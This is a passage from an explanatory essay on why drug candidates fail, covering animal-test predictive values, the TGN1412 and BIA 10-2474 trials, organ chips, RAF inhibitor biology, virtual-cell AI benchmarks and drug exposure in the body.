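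T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals before they act, one from a fragment of a microbe and the other through a surface protein called CD28. The antibody TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. Its developer, TeGenero, expected it mainly to multiply the regulatory T cells that restrain the immune system, because a different antibody, which binds rat CD28, had done so in rats.

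Macaques had tolerated 50 mg/kg, 500 times the dose the men received. They seemed a suitable species because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds is the same in macaques and people. But in 2010 Eastwood and colleagues at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported that the two species differ in which cells carry the protein. Effector memory T cells remain after infections and can react quickly. In people many of these cells carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it as they mature. The antibody therefore had nothing to bind to on the macaque cells most likely to cause a cytokine storm.

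Testing TGN1412 on human cells would not have been enough to prevent the disaster, because such a test can miss a toxicity in people if the cells are in the wrong conditions. When researchers later added the antibody to human blood cells in solution, the cells barely responded. They released large amounts of cytokines only when the researchers changed the set-up, for example by fixing the antibody to a surface.

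The dose was also too high, although it was well below the 1.6 mg/kg or so that the usual calculation from the macaque results would have allowed. The men received 0.1 mg/kg, which a British government expert group later estimated was enough to occupy about 90 per cent of the CD28 on their T cells. Later trials of the same antibody started at about a thousandth of that dose and caused no cytokine storm. In 2007, European regulators advised developers of high-risk drugs to start from the smallest dose expected to have any effect, and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers.

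### BIA 10-2474 and brain injury

The Portuguese company Bial hoped its drug BIA 10-2474 would relieve pain by blocking FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. In a trial in Rennes, France, more than 80 volunteers had taken the drug without serious harm before six men began taking 50 mg a day in January 2016. One of the six developed neurological symptoms on the fifth day and died a week later. Others in the group had headaches, memory loss and poor coordination, and brain scans showed damage to the hippocampus and the brain stem. At least two had lasting problems.

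Blocking FAAH probably did not injure the volunteers, since other companies had given people FAAH inhibitors without such injuries. An off-target effect, like torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, is a more likely cause. About 5 mg a day was enough to block FAAH almost completely, so a 50 mg dose did little more than raise the chance that the drug would act on other molecules. Van Esbroeck and colleagues reported in 2017 that BIA 10-2474 also blocks several enzymes that process fats, while a safer FAAH inhibitor from Pfizer does not block them. BIA 10-2474 also disturbed the balance of fats in human nerve cells grown in the laboratory.

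This makes an off-target effect plausible, but nobody has shown that blocking any of these enzymes causes the kind of damage seen in the volunteers. It is also unclear why one man died while another on the same dose had no symptoms. The drug may have built up over several days, or some of the men may have been unusually susceptible. Studies in several animal species gave no clear warning, but without a known cause, we can't tell whether a difference between species explains this. BIA 10-2474 is therefore weaker evidence about animal tests than fialuridine or TGN1412.

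### How often animals give the right warning

The best-known estimate of how often animal tests miss a toxic effect comes from Olson and colleagues, who in 2000 looked at 150 drugs that had caused toxic effects in people. Animals had shown a similar effect in 71 per cent of cases. Filipova and colleagues give the separate figures as 63 per cent for non-rodents and 43 per cent for rodents. About 35 per cent of the effects therefore appeared in both groups, 28 per cent only in non-rodents and 8 per cent only in rodents, so testing in a second species adds a good deal.

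The match between toxicity findings in animals and people also varied by organ. Liu and Fan (2026) report in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* that it was above 80 per cent for effects on the blood, gut and heart but below 35 per cent for the skin.

Olson and colleagues started with effects already seen in people, so their 71 per cent figure doesn't measure false alarms. The IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, counted both missed toxic effects and false alarms for 182 drugs. Animals had shown a toxic effect in 48 per cent of the cases where people had one (the sensitivity), and no toxic effect in 84 per cent of the cases where people had none (the specificity).

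Suppose 1,000 drugs go through animal tests with these error rates, and 200 of them are toxic in people:

| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Not toxic in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The animal tests identify 96 of the toxic drugs, miss 104, and wrongly flag 128 that are not toxic in people. A drug that is toxic in animals therefore has a 96 in 224, or 43 per cent, chance of being toxic in people. This is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, which is the chance that a drug with no toxicity in animals also has none in people, is 672 out of 776, or nearly 87 per cent. The consortium reported it as 86 per cent.

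In this example, 80 per cent of the drugs are safe to begin with, so a clean animal result only lowers the risk of toxicity from 20 to 13 per cent. Liu and Fan nevertheless describe the negative predictive value of 86 per cent as strong prediction. Predictive values also depend on how common the harm is. If only 20 of the 1,000 drugs were toxic, the same animal tests would be no better or worse, but their negative predictive value would be nearly 99 per cent and their positive predictive value about 6 per cent.

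A likelihood ratio avoids this problem by measuring how much a result should change the odds. For a toxic finding, it is the share of toxic drugs that test positive divided by the share of safe drugs that test positive, which here is 0.48 ÷ 0.16, or 3. This raises the odds of toxicity from 1:4 to 3:4, which is again a probability of 43 per cent. A clean result divides the odds by only about 1.6 (0.84 ÷ 0.52).

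A developer deciding whether to worry about a toxic finding in dogs needs the positive predictive value or the likelihood ratio, while estimating how many harmful drugs get through requires the sensitivity. Defenders of animal tests can quote 86 per cent and critics can quote 48 per cent from the same study.

Some false alarms result from how the tests work. Kuepfer, Clayton and colleagues (2017) point out in *A model-based assay design to reproduce in vivo patterns* that a standard rodent guideline requires a top dose high enough to cause toxic effects. Patients may never reach such doses. As with any preclinical test, nobody knows how many of the rejected drugs would have harmed people.

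### Likelihood ratios for 7,565 drugs

Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, calculated likelihood ratios from two commercial databases covering 7,565 drugs. For each side effect, they compared the drugs that caused it in animals with the drugs that caused it in people. They treated a ratio above 10 as strong and a ratio of 1 or less as useless.

For whole organ systems, most ratios were low to moderate. The ratio was above 10 for infections, below 5 for immune, kidney and muscle problems, and among the lowest for nervous system and psychiatric problems. Findings in monkeys were more predictive than those in other species, with a median ratio of about 4. Specific findings predicted better than broad ones. Among small-molecule drugs, the ratio was 16 for a shortage of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 10 for anaemia. Across all drugs, it was only 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity",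 which covers many kinds of liver damage.

Clean results were much less informative. Most of the ratios for the absence of a side effect were close to 1, so not seeing an effect in animals was very little evidence that people would be spared. A clean result also had little value in the IQ example, even though the consortium's 86 per cent seems to suggest the opposite.

The very high ratios deserve less trust. Gastrointestinal perforation in dogs has an infinite ratio because 127 drugs caused it in both dogs and people and none caused it only in dogs. This may reflect what gets into the databases more than biology. For heart rhythm problems in dogs, an AI system built to query the results gave a ratio of about 3.5 billion. That figure probably comes from dividing by a tiny number in place of zero, since a comparison of 7,565 drugs can't support a ratio that high.

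The method also doesn't require the animal finding to come before the human one. For example, the link between bowel infections with *C. difficile* in animals and people comes mainly from mouse studies of antibiotics, and researchers have developed mouse models to reproduce this human disease. Such a match doesn't show that an animal test would have predicted the disease in people. Liu and Fan also recorded only whether each side effect occurred, not how severe it was. When they restricted the analysis to animals and people with similar exposure, the number of side effects with a significant match fell from 850 to 94, partly because few drugs had the necessary data.

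### Harms too rare to see

Some toxic effects show up only after approval because they are rare. If a drug harms a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a trial would need to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. With 3,000 patients, the chance is 26 per cent.

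One case is often not enough to reveal that a drug is toxic, because doctors may blame something else. A harm that resembles a common illness is even harder to recognise. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many older patients have heart attacks without taking any drug, so researchers had to compare rates in large groups to detect the increase. Nahle (2026), in *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, cites Vioxx as a failure of animal testing, but the human trials before approval had not established the risk either.

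Liver injury is the best-known example of a rare harm that trials can miss. *Improving drug-induced liver injury prediction using graph neural networks* distinguishes intrinsic injury, which usually depends on the dose and is fairly predictable, from idiosyncratic injury, which affects a few patients unpredictably, often after weeks or months. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug troglitazone in trials before its US approval in 1997, and none of them died of liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 830. Liver failure appeared once many more people were taking the drug, and its maker withdrew it in 2000.

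Developers can partly get around the rarity of liver failure by looking for a milder, more common sign of liver damage. When a drug damages liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 should therefore cause this kind of jaundice in about one in 1,000, and a trial that treats 3,000 patients will probably include a case.

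The rule of three also applies to animals. If 50 rats take a drug and none falls ill, the true rate in rats could still be 6 per cent. So an animal study can miss a rare reaction even in a species as susceptible as people. This may partly explain why, in one study that Filipova and colleagues cite, animal tests had identified only 19 per cent of the serious side effects found after approval.

### Liver chips, organoids and cell tests

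A liver chip is a small device in which human liver cells grow alongside other cell types while fluid flows past them. Emulate tested its Liver-Chip on 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were known, without telling the experimenters which were toxic. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip identified 87 per cent of the toxic drugs and flagged none of the safe ones as toxic. The chip also distinguished some toxic drugs from safe ones with similar structures, which is harder than telling unrelated drugs apart.

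Twenty-seven drugs are too few to be sure of these rates. Even if 13 of them had been safe and the chips had flagged none of those, the underlying false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. Catching 13 of 15 toxic drugs, for example, gives a sensitivity of 87 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 98. The often quoted estimate that such chips could be worth over $3 billion a year to the industry depends on these error rates.

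Organoids are small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, and researchers can test many drugs on them at once. In 2021, Shinozawa and colleagues tested 238 marketed drugs in human liver organoids and reported sensitivity and specificity of about 89 per cent each. This test set is much larger, but the drugs' effects on patients were also already known.

A test's error rates depend heavily on the threshold researchers set for calling a drug toxic. In *Integration of in vitro and in silico approaches enables prediction*, Geci, Sayin and colleagues (2026) combined 17 sets of cell experiments covering 241 drugs. The concentrations that harmed cells overlapped too much between safe and harmful drugs to distinguish them well on their own. The peak concentration in patients' blood separated the two groups better, and the ratio of that peak to the concentration that harmed cells did better still.

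With a threshold of 1.1 per cent for this ratio, the method flagged 97 per cent of the most harmful drugs and correctly cleared 82 per cent of the safe ones. Raising the threshold to 25 per cent eliminated false alarms, but the method then flagged only 51 per cent of the most harmful drugs. Geci and colleagues preferred the higher threshold because a blood concentration of only about 1 per cent of the toxic one seemed too low to explain harm. The lower threshold worked best on these same drugs, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Before a first human trial, developers would also have to predict the blood concentration instead of measuring it.

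Applied to 1,000 drugs of which 200 are toxic, the published error rates would give these results:

| Test | Drugs in test set | Toxic drugs caught | Toxic drugs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (IQ Consortium) | 182 | 96 | 104 | 128 |
| Liver-Chip | 27 | 174 | 26 | 0 |
| Liver organoids | 238 | 177 | 23 | 89 |
| Cell tests and blood level, low threshold | about 160 | 194 | 6 | 144 |
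| Cell tests and blood level, high threshold | about 160 | 102 | 98 | 0 |

The animal figures cover harm to any organ, while the other tests cover only the liver, so the table doesn't show that a liver chip could replace an animal study. A drug that passes all the liver tests may still damage the heart or, like BIA 10-2474, the brain. The liver tests also used drugs with well-known effects, many of them clearly toxic or clearly safe and so easier to classify. New candidates are likely to include more borderline cases. Still, the results for liver injury are good enough to justify larger tests on drugs whose effects researchers do not yet know.

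The best threshold depends on the decision. A chemist choosing among hundreds of similar molecules can tolerate many false alarms, but a company about to abandon its only candidate can't. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, makes a similar point about computer models, drawing on a paper he wrote with Andreas Bender and others. Two models can have nearly the same overall score, yet one may be better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting harmful ones.

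### US rules on animal tests

US law no longer requires animal tests before human trials. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, signed in December 2022, removed a 1938 mandate and allows cell tests, organ chips and computer models as alternatives. But it doesn't ban animal tests, and developers still have to convince the FDA that a trial is reasonably safe. In September 2024, the agency accepted a liver chip into a pilot programme for new drug development tools, as Soheili and colleagues report. Acceptance begins an evaluation and doesn't mean the FDA has approved the chip to replace animal tests.

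In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody. In December 2025, it issued draft guidance on simpler safety studies for these drugs, including fewer long studies in monkeys. Nahle, who works for an animal welfare group, welcomes these changes but warns that the methods replacing animal studies will produce some wrong results, and that some drugs that pass them will fail in trials.

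Antibodies are in some respects a sensible place to start replacing animal tests. Many bind only to human proteins or to very similar ones in monkeys, so other animals are of little use, and TGN1412 showed that even monkey results can be misleading. But Liu and Fan found that a toxic finding in monkeys roughly quadruples the odds of the same problem in people, both for antibodies and similar drugs and for small molecules. Dropping monkey studies would therefore lose some real warnings unless the replacement tests catch the same harms, which liver chips cannot do for an antibody whose main danger is to the immune system.

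## What is not known about the inside of the cell

When researchers pick a target, they predict what a cell will do once a drug changes one of its molecules. Biologists can name nearly all of a human cell's proteins, but they often don't know what a protein does, which others it works with in a given tissue, or how fast it acts.

### Missing functions, interactions and rates

Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the notes to a 2026 essay on drug discovery. In 2018 the Human Proteome Project, an international effort to catalogue these proteins, counted about 1,260 that researchers had detected in human samples but whose function was unknown. Researchers know what many others do only in general terms. Kinases, for example, are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate to them. Needham and colleagues estimated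 in 2019 that human proteins have more than 100,000 sites where kinases attach phosphate, and that researchers had identified the responsible kinase for under 5 per cent of them. This means nobody can list everything that will change when a drug blocks a kinase, as many cancer drugs do.

Which proteins work together also depends on the type of cell. In 2021 the BioPlex project reported using 10,128 human proteins, one at a time, as bait in a line of kidney cells to see which other proteins stuck to them. The team found 118,162 interactions. When it repeated about half the experiments in bowel cancer cells, many proteins had different partners. The Tabula Sapiens atlas distinguishes 475 cell types in 24 human tissues, and cells also change in disease.

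Measurements of reaction rates and concentrations are scarcer still. Even for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, researchers had measured the maximum speed of only about a tenth of the enzyme reactions by 2016. In 2009 Chen and colleagues modelled how one family of growth receptors passes on its signal. They needed about 500 equations and over 200 rates and starting amounts, many of which they had to estimate by fitting the model to experiments. Very different sets of values fitted about equally well. Such sets often give similar predictions for new experiments that resemble the past ones, but a drug can push a cell into a state where their predictions differ.

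Knowledge of the inside of the cell is limited partly by the instruments. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, points out that the best method for studying a cell records 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. No existing tool can measure many variables quickly without harming the cell.

### Why RAF inhibitors work in some cells and backfire in others

RAF proteins relay a growth signal. A growth factor outside the cell activates a receptor, which triggers the activation of RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK in turn, and ERK switches on genes for cell division. About half of melanomas have a mutation that keeps one of the RAF proteins, BRAF, active all the time, even without a signal from RAS. There is therefore good reason to block BRAF, and doing so works in melanoma. In a phase 3 trial published in 2011, the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib shrank tumours substantially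 in 48 per cent of patients, compared with 5 per cent on chemotherapy.

Some bowel cancers have the same mutation, but only one of 21 patients given vemurafenib for such tumours had a confirmed response. Prahallad and colleagues offered an explanation in 2012. ERK normally restrains the steps above it, and this restraint weakens when the drug lowers ERK's activity. Bowel cancer cells have plenty of a growth receptor called EGFR, which then becomes more active and restores the signal through RAS and other RAF proteins. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so the signal stays low for longer.

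A small calculation shows how much feedback can absorb. Let *a* be the share of RAF activity that the drug leaves intact, and suppose the signal settles where

signal = 10*a* ÷ (1 + 9 × signal)

In an example with invented numbers, a drug that blocks 80 per cent of RAF activity lowers the signal by only 58 per cent, because a weaker signal also triggers less of the feedback that restrains it. Lowering the signal by 80 per cent takes a 94 per cent block, which may need a dose that patients can't tolerate. Predicting the result for a real tumour would require the real values.

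BRAF inhibitors work better against bowel cancer when EGFR is blocked as well. In a trial published in 2019, a later BRAF inhibitor plus cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR, shrank tumours in 20 per cent of bowel cancer patients with the mutation, compared with 2 per cent of those who took cetuximab with chemotherapy. BRAF inhibitors and cetuximab each did little without the other, so a search that tested one drug at a time would probably have rejected both.

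In melanoma, the usual problem is that the tumour starts growing again, often within a year. Some resistant tumours make large amounts of COT, a protein that activates MEK without RAF. Others rely on growth receptors that also signal through a separate pathway. In these tumours, the cells can grow even though the drug still blocks its target.

RAF inhibitors can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In 2010, three research groups reported that the drugs raise ERK activity in cells with normal BRAF and active RAS. In such cells RAF proteins work in pairs, and a drug molecule that blocks one partner activates the other. If the drug binds a share *p* of RAF molecules and binding is independent, the share of pairs with exactly one blocked partner is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That share is 18 per cent when *p* is 0.1, 50 per cent at 0.5, and 18 per cent again at 0.9, when both partners are blocked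 in most pairs. The signal therefore rises at low doses and falls at high ones. Vemurafenib binds the second partner less readily than the first, which widens the range of doses that activate the pathway. The mutant BRAF in melanoma can work alone, so it has no partner for the drug to activate.

This harmed patients. In the 2011 trial, 18 per cent of those on vemurafenib developed new skin tumours, mostly of a treatable kind. A later study found RAS mutations in 21 of 35 such tumours, which suggests that the drug had sped up the growth of cells that were already abnormal. Doctors now usually add a drug that blocks MEK, the next protein in the pathway. In a 2012 trial, this cut the rate of these skin cancers from 19 to 7 per cent and increased the median time before the melanoma grew again from 5.8 to 9.4 months.

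### Cancer drugs that did not need their targets

Researchers at least knew what RAF inhibitors were acting on. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, tested whether the same was true of ten other cancer drugs at various stages of clinical testing. The drugs had six supposed targets. According to *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, five were proteins that cancer cells were thought to need to survive. The sixth was caspase-3, a protein that helps damaged cells self-destruct, which one of the drugs was meant to activate.

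The team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene for each drug's target protein in cancer cells. If cancer cells need the protein, they should die or grow more slowly without it. If the drug kills cells by acting on that protein, the drug should have no effect on cells that lack the protein.

Both predictions were wrong. The cells grew normally without the proteins they were supposed to need, and the drugs killed them as effectively as they killed cells that had the proteins. MDedge quotes the team as finding "clear evidence of target-independent cell killing" for all ten drugs. The researchers then looked for the real target of one drug, OTS964, by checking which genes had mutated in cells that had become resistant to it. They found that it kills cells by blocking CDK11, a protein cells need to divide, rather than its supposed target, PBK.

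The earlier evidence for these targets came mostly from RNA interference, which destroys the messages that cells use to make a protein, and from drugs that block the protein. Both methods can also affect other molecules. If the interference kills cells through one unintended effect and the drug kills them through another, the two experiments seem to confirm each other. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, describes such a case. Both methods had suggested that several cancers need a protein called MELK. Deleting its gene had no effect on the cells, and they remained sensitive to the MELK drug then in trials.

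Cells may adapt to the loss of a gene in the weeks before researchers test them. That could explain why they grew normally, but not why the drugs still worked, since a drug can't act through a protein that isn't there. A more serious limitation is that the team used only established cancer cell lines, as MDedge notes. In a patient, the target might matter in other ways, for example to the immune system. Ten hand-picked drugs also can't show how common the problem is, despite the word "common" in the title.

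If a drug with this problem fails in a trial, we learn little about its supposed target, although the result will be recorded as an efficacy failure against that target. Choosing patients whose tumours contain a lot of the supposed target wouldn't help. The check is cheap compared with a trial, and Lin and colleagues suggest that developers do it before testing a drug in people.

### Predicting how a cell will respond

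Several groups are training AI models, often called virtual cells, to predict how cells respond to a perturbation, which is a deliberate change such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. A model takes the perturbation and the activity of each gene in untreated cells, and predicts the activity of each gene afterwards. Researchers measure the true response with Perturb-seq, a method in which they alter different genes in different cells and then count the RNA copies of every gene in each cell. They score a model on perturbations that they left out of its training data.

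Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, which first learn general patterns from large collections of cells. In one test, the models saw what happened when researchers boosted each of 100 genes alone and 62 pairs of genes together, and had to predict the results for 62 other pairs. The competing baseline was a formula that adds up the two separate effects:

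activity with both = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

All seven models had larger errors than this formula. The formula can't predict interactions, where a pair's combined effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects, so a model could be most useful there. But none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

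The models did no better on genes that were not altered in the training data. None of the models tested consistently beat the average response to all the perturbations in that data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep learning methods, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as leading models. Averages do well because many perturbations cause similar changes, such as a general stress response. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the 2023 paper that introduced one of the seven models, had reported that its model beat the alternatives, but its simplest baseline for single genes was to predict no change, which is easier to beat than the average response.

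Critics of these benchmarks blame the scoring, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026). Suppose 30 of 1,000 genes change by 1 unit, and measurement noise adds 0.04 per gene to the squared error. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 30 + 40 = 70. A model that correctly predicts half of the 30 changes, but is typically off by 0.15 on every gene, has a total of 15 + 40 + 22.5 = 77.5. Its error is higher, even though only it identifies any of the affected genes.

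This is a fair criticism of average error, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they scored the models by correlation and when they scored them on only the genes that changed most. Foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the question as open. The 2025 results are good evidence that those models had not learned general rules of cell behaviour, but average error is little help in judging whether a model is good enough to shortlist experiments.

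### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest for such models. For the first one, in 2025, it measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. It scored the models' predictions on how well they distinguished the perturbations, how well they identified the genes that changed, and their average error. Almost all the models had a larger average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures, and some raised their scores partly by rescaling their predictions. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines across all the measures.

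The 2026 contest was harder. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they received only data on untreated cells, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). The final score combined six measures. The gene sequencing company Illumina won with 0.44, and the runner-up scored 0.33, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

The leading teams started from the results of experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line, rather than asking a model to work out the answer from scratch. They could do this because earlier public datasets already covered nearly all of the 300 genes. Illumina (2026) credits its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The second-placed team, two independent researchers, used only public data, cleaning and combining 222 datasets from 128 studies.

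Arc analyzed leading models on the contest's practice data and found that they underestimate how differently cells respond. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the similarity between the real responses was 0.55, while for the predicted responses it was 0.77 to 0.89. The models had mostly learned what cells have in common, so they would tend to miss a difference like the one between melanoma and bowel cancer cells treated with a RAF inhibitor.

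Most models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Even if its list included every gene that really changed, more than nine in ten entries would be wrong, so a biologist could not rely on the list alone to choose which genes to test.

The newest result is stronger. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Google DeepMind and its partners that learned from 564 million cell profiles. The researchers trained it to predict how each response differs from the average, so that it couldn't do well just by repeating the average. They also allowed for differences between repeated experiments, which limit how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma captured 49 per cent of the achievable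 signal, compared with 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

The team then used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. They simulated the effects of 15,000 compounds and of reducing the activity of each gene in the genome, then tested some of the model's suggestions in the laboratory. Several compounds increased the surface protein that the immune cells target, and the immune cells killed more of the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. An imperfect model is useful here because a wrong suggestion wastes only one laboratory test. The model would have to be much more accurate to replace that test, and its predictions would still apply only to cells in a dish.

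### Too many combinations to test

Laboratories can't close the gap by testing everything. With 20,000 genes, the number of pairs is 20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2, or about 200 million. Cell type, dose and time multiply that further:

| What researchers vary | Experiments needed |
|---|---|
| Single genes in one cell type | 20,000 |
| Pairs of genes in one cell type | 200 million |
| Pairs in 400 cell types | 80 billion |
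| Pairs in 400 cell types, with three strengths for each change and three time points | 2.2 trillion |

At 100 cells per experiment, the experiments in the last row would take over 200 trillion cells, several times as many as there are in a human body. Testing sets of three genes would multiply the number of experiments by several thousand again.

Most of these experiments would be uninformative. In the data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used, only about 4 per cent of the measurements on pairs differed detectably from the sum of the separate effects. Researchers could skip the uninformative experiments if they knew in advance where the interactions were, but the 2025 models predicted interactions no better than an assumption of no change did.

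### Why protein structure was easier to predict

Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence also involves far too many possibilities to check, yet AI largely solved it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in 2020, in a blind contest that researchers had held every two years since 1994. It had learned from about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. Scientists had been depositing these in one public archive since the 1970s, in a common format that gives each atom's position. Most of these proteins have one main shape, so the correct answer was clear.

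Proteins obey the same physics in every species, so a structure from a bacterium helps to predict a human one. Deep Phenotype notes that proteins that share only 20 to 25 per cent of their sequence routinely fold the same way. Researchers can't pool data on cells and diseases across species so freely. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, for example, reproduce only about 30 per cent of the protein changes in patients.

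Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, argue that clear labels matter more than the amount of data. The amount of data doesn't explain AlphaFold's success, since the database of its predictions takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, while today's collections of single-cell data take up 10 to 50. A photograph can be clearly labeled as showing a cat or not, but whether a compound is toxic to the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's other drugs and how researchers measure the damage. Even a cell line changes over the years, so repeating an experiment later can produce a different result.

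Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape what will happen when a drug blocks the protein in a living cell. Chemists used the structure of BRAF to design vemurafenib, but researchers needed experiments in cells to find that the drug could activate the pathway it was meant to block.

### Koller's case for more data

Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, calls for much more data in her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*. She argues that AI has mostly improved the design of molecules, while most failures begin earlier, with the choice of mechanism. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* describes this as building "better keys" for the "wrong locks". Koller estimates that a causal model of human cells would need about 1,000 times as much data as now exists, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据*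 (2026). She also doubts that an AI could find new disease mechanisms just by reading the literature, because nobody has measured most of them.

AstraZeneca's record supports her view of where failures begin. The company tightened its requirements for evidence about the target, exposure and choice of patients, and the share of its candidates that completed phase 3 rose from 4 to 19 per cent. It said the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong hypothesis about the disease, but that is its own interpretation, and no one has published a breakdown of the remaining failures.

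The factor of 1,000 is less certain. Deep Phenotype multiplies about 19,400 genes by a few hundred cell types to get roughly 10 million experimental conditions, then compares this with about 10,000 existing perturbations. But the 10 million includes each gene once per cell type, while the 10,000 includes each perturbation only once, however many cell types researchers tested it in. One dataset on Deep Phenotype's list covers the whole genome in 16 cell types. If it includes most genes in each, it alone contains about 300,000 conditions, and the gap is closer to a factor of 30. For pairs of genes, the gap would still be a factor of several hundred thousand.

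Researchers also may not need to measure every condition if a model can predict some of them. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures and has predicted more than 214 million, over a thousand times as many. The size of the data gap therefore depends on how well models generalise from one cell type to another, and the 2026 contest suggests that they still do this poorly for whatever is specific to a cell type.

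Koller says the scarce data are those that show what happens after a deliberate change (a perturbation), not those that describe undisturbed cells, and the evidence favours her view. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that learning from large collections of undisturbed cells improved their predictions only slightly. Their best method was a simple linear model that used perturbation data from another cell line. Koller has a commercial interest in this conclusion because insitro's business depends on producing perturbation data. None of insitro's drugs has yet shown a benefit in patients.

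But more of the same experiments may not be enough. Many of the cells that matter most in disease don't grow well in a laboratory, so researchers rely on cell lines that are easy to keep. Plesa argues that the field needs instruments that can follow a living cell over time, since a cell constantly senses its surroundings and adjusts its behavior. Feedback like that in the RAF pathway develops over hours, and a measurement at a single moment can miss it. Aviv Regev, who leads research at the drug company Genentech, suggests in Nuwer (2026), *Aviv Regev*, that AI can also help researchers choose which data to collect next and avoid many uninformative experiments.

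Koller's doubts about learning from the literature seem right for reaction rates and rarely studied cells, but less so for published facts that nobody has yet combined. Well before 2012, researchers knew that ERK restrains the steps above it and that many bowel cancers rely on EGFR. A careful reader could have suspected from this that vemurafenib alone would do badly in bowel cancer. How badly depended on amounts and rates in the patients' tumours, which were not in the literature.

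## What the whole body adds: dose, organs and differences between patients

A drug that works in a dish still has to reach the right cells in a patient, at a high enough concentration and for long enough, without doing too much harm elsewhere. Researchers choose the concentration in a dish, but in a patient it depends on the gut, liver, blood and kidneys as well as the dose.

### From the tablet to the tissue

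A swallowed drug must first dissolve and pass through the gut wall, a step called absorption. Blood then carries the drug straight from the gut to the liver, whose enzymes may break down much of it before it reaches the rest of the body. Pharmacologists call this loss the first-pass effect. The remaining drug spreads through the blood and tissues, but much of it may stick to proteins in the blood, and only unbound molecules can act on a target. Some tissues are also hard to enter. Blood vessels in the brain, for example, have tight walls and pumps that push many drugs back out. Meanwhile, the liver and kidneys keep removing the drug, a process called clearance.

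Take an invented cancer drug that produces half of its maximum effect on cells in a dish at 1 micromolar (µM), which for this molecule is 0.5 milligrams per litre. This concentration is its IC50. A patient swallows 200 mg:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Dose swallowed | 200 mg |
| The gut absorbs 80% | 160 mg |
| The liver lets half through | 80 mg |
| The drug spreads through the equivalent of 80 litres | 1 mg per litre, or 2 µM |
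| 95% sticks to blood proteins | 0.1 µM unbound |
| The unbound concentration in the tumour is half that in the blood | 0.05 µM |

A standard blood test would look encouraging, because the total concentration is twice the IC50. But the tumour is exposed to only a twentieth of the IC50. In the simplest model of how drugs act,

share of maximum effect = concentration ÷ (concentration + IC50)

so the drug has about 5 per cent of its maximum effect. Reaching half the maximum would take a dose of 4,000 mg.

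### The therapeutic window

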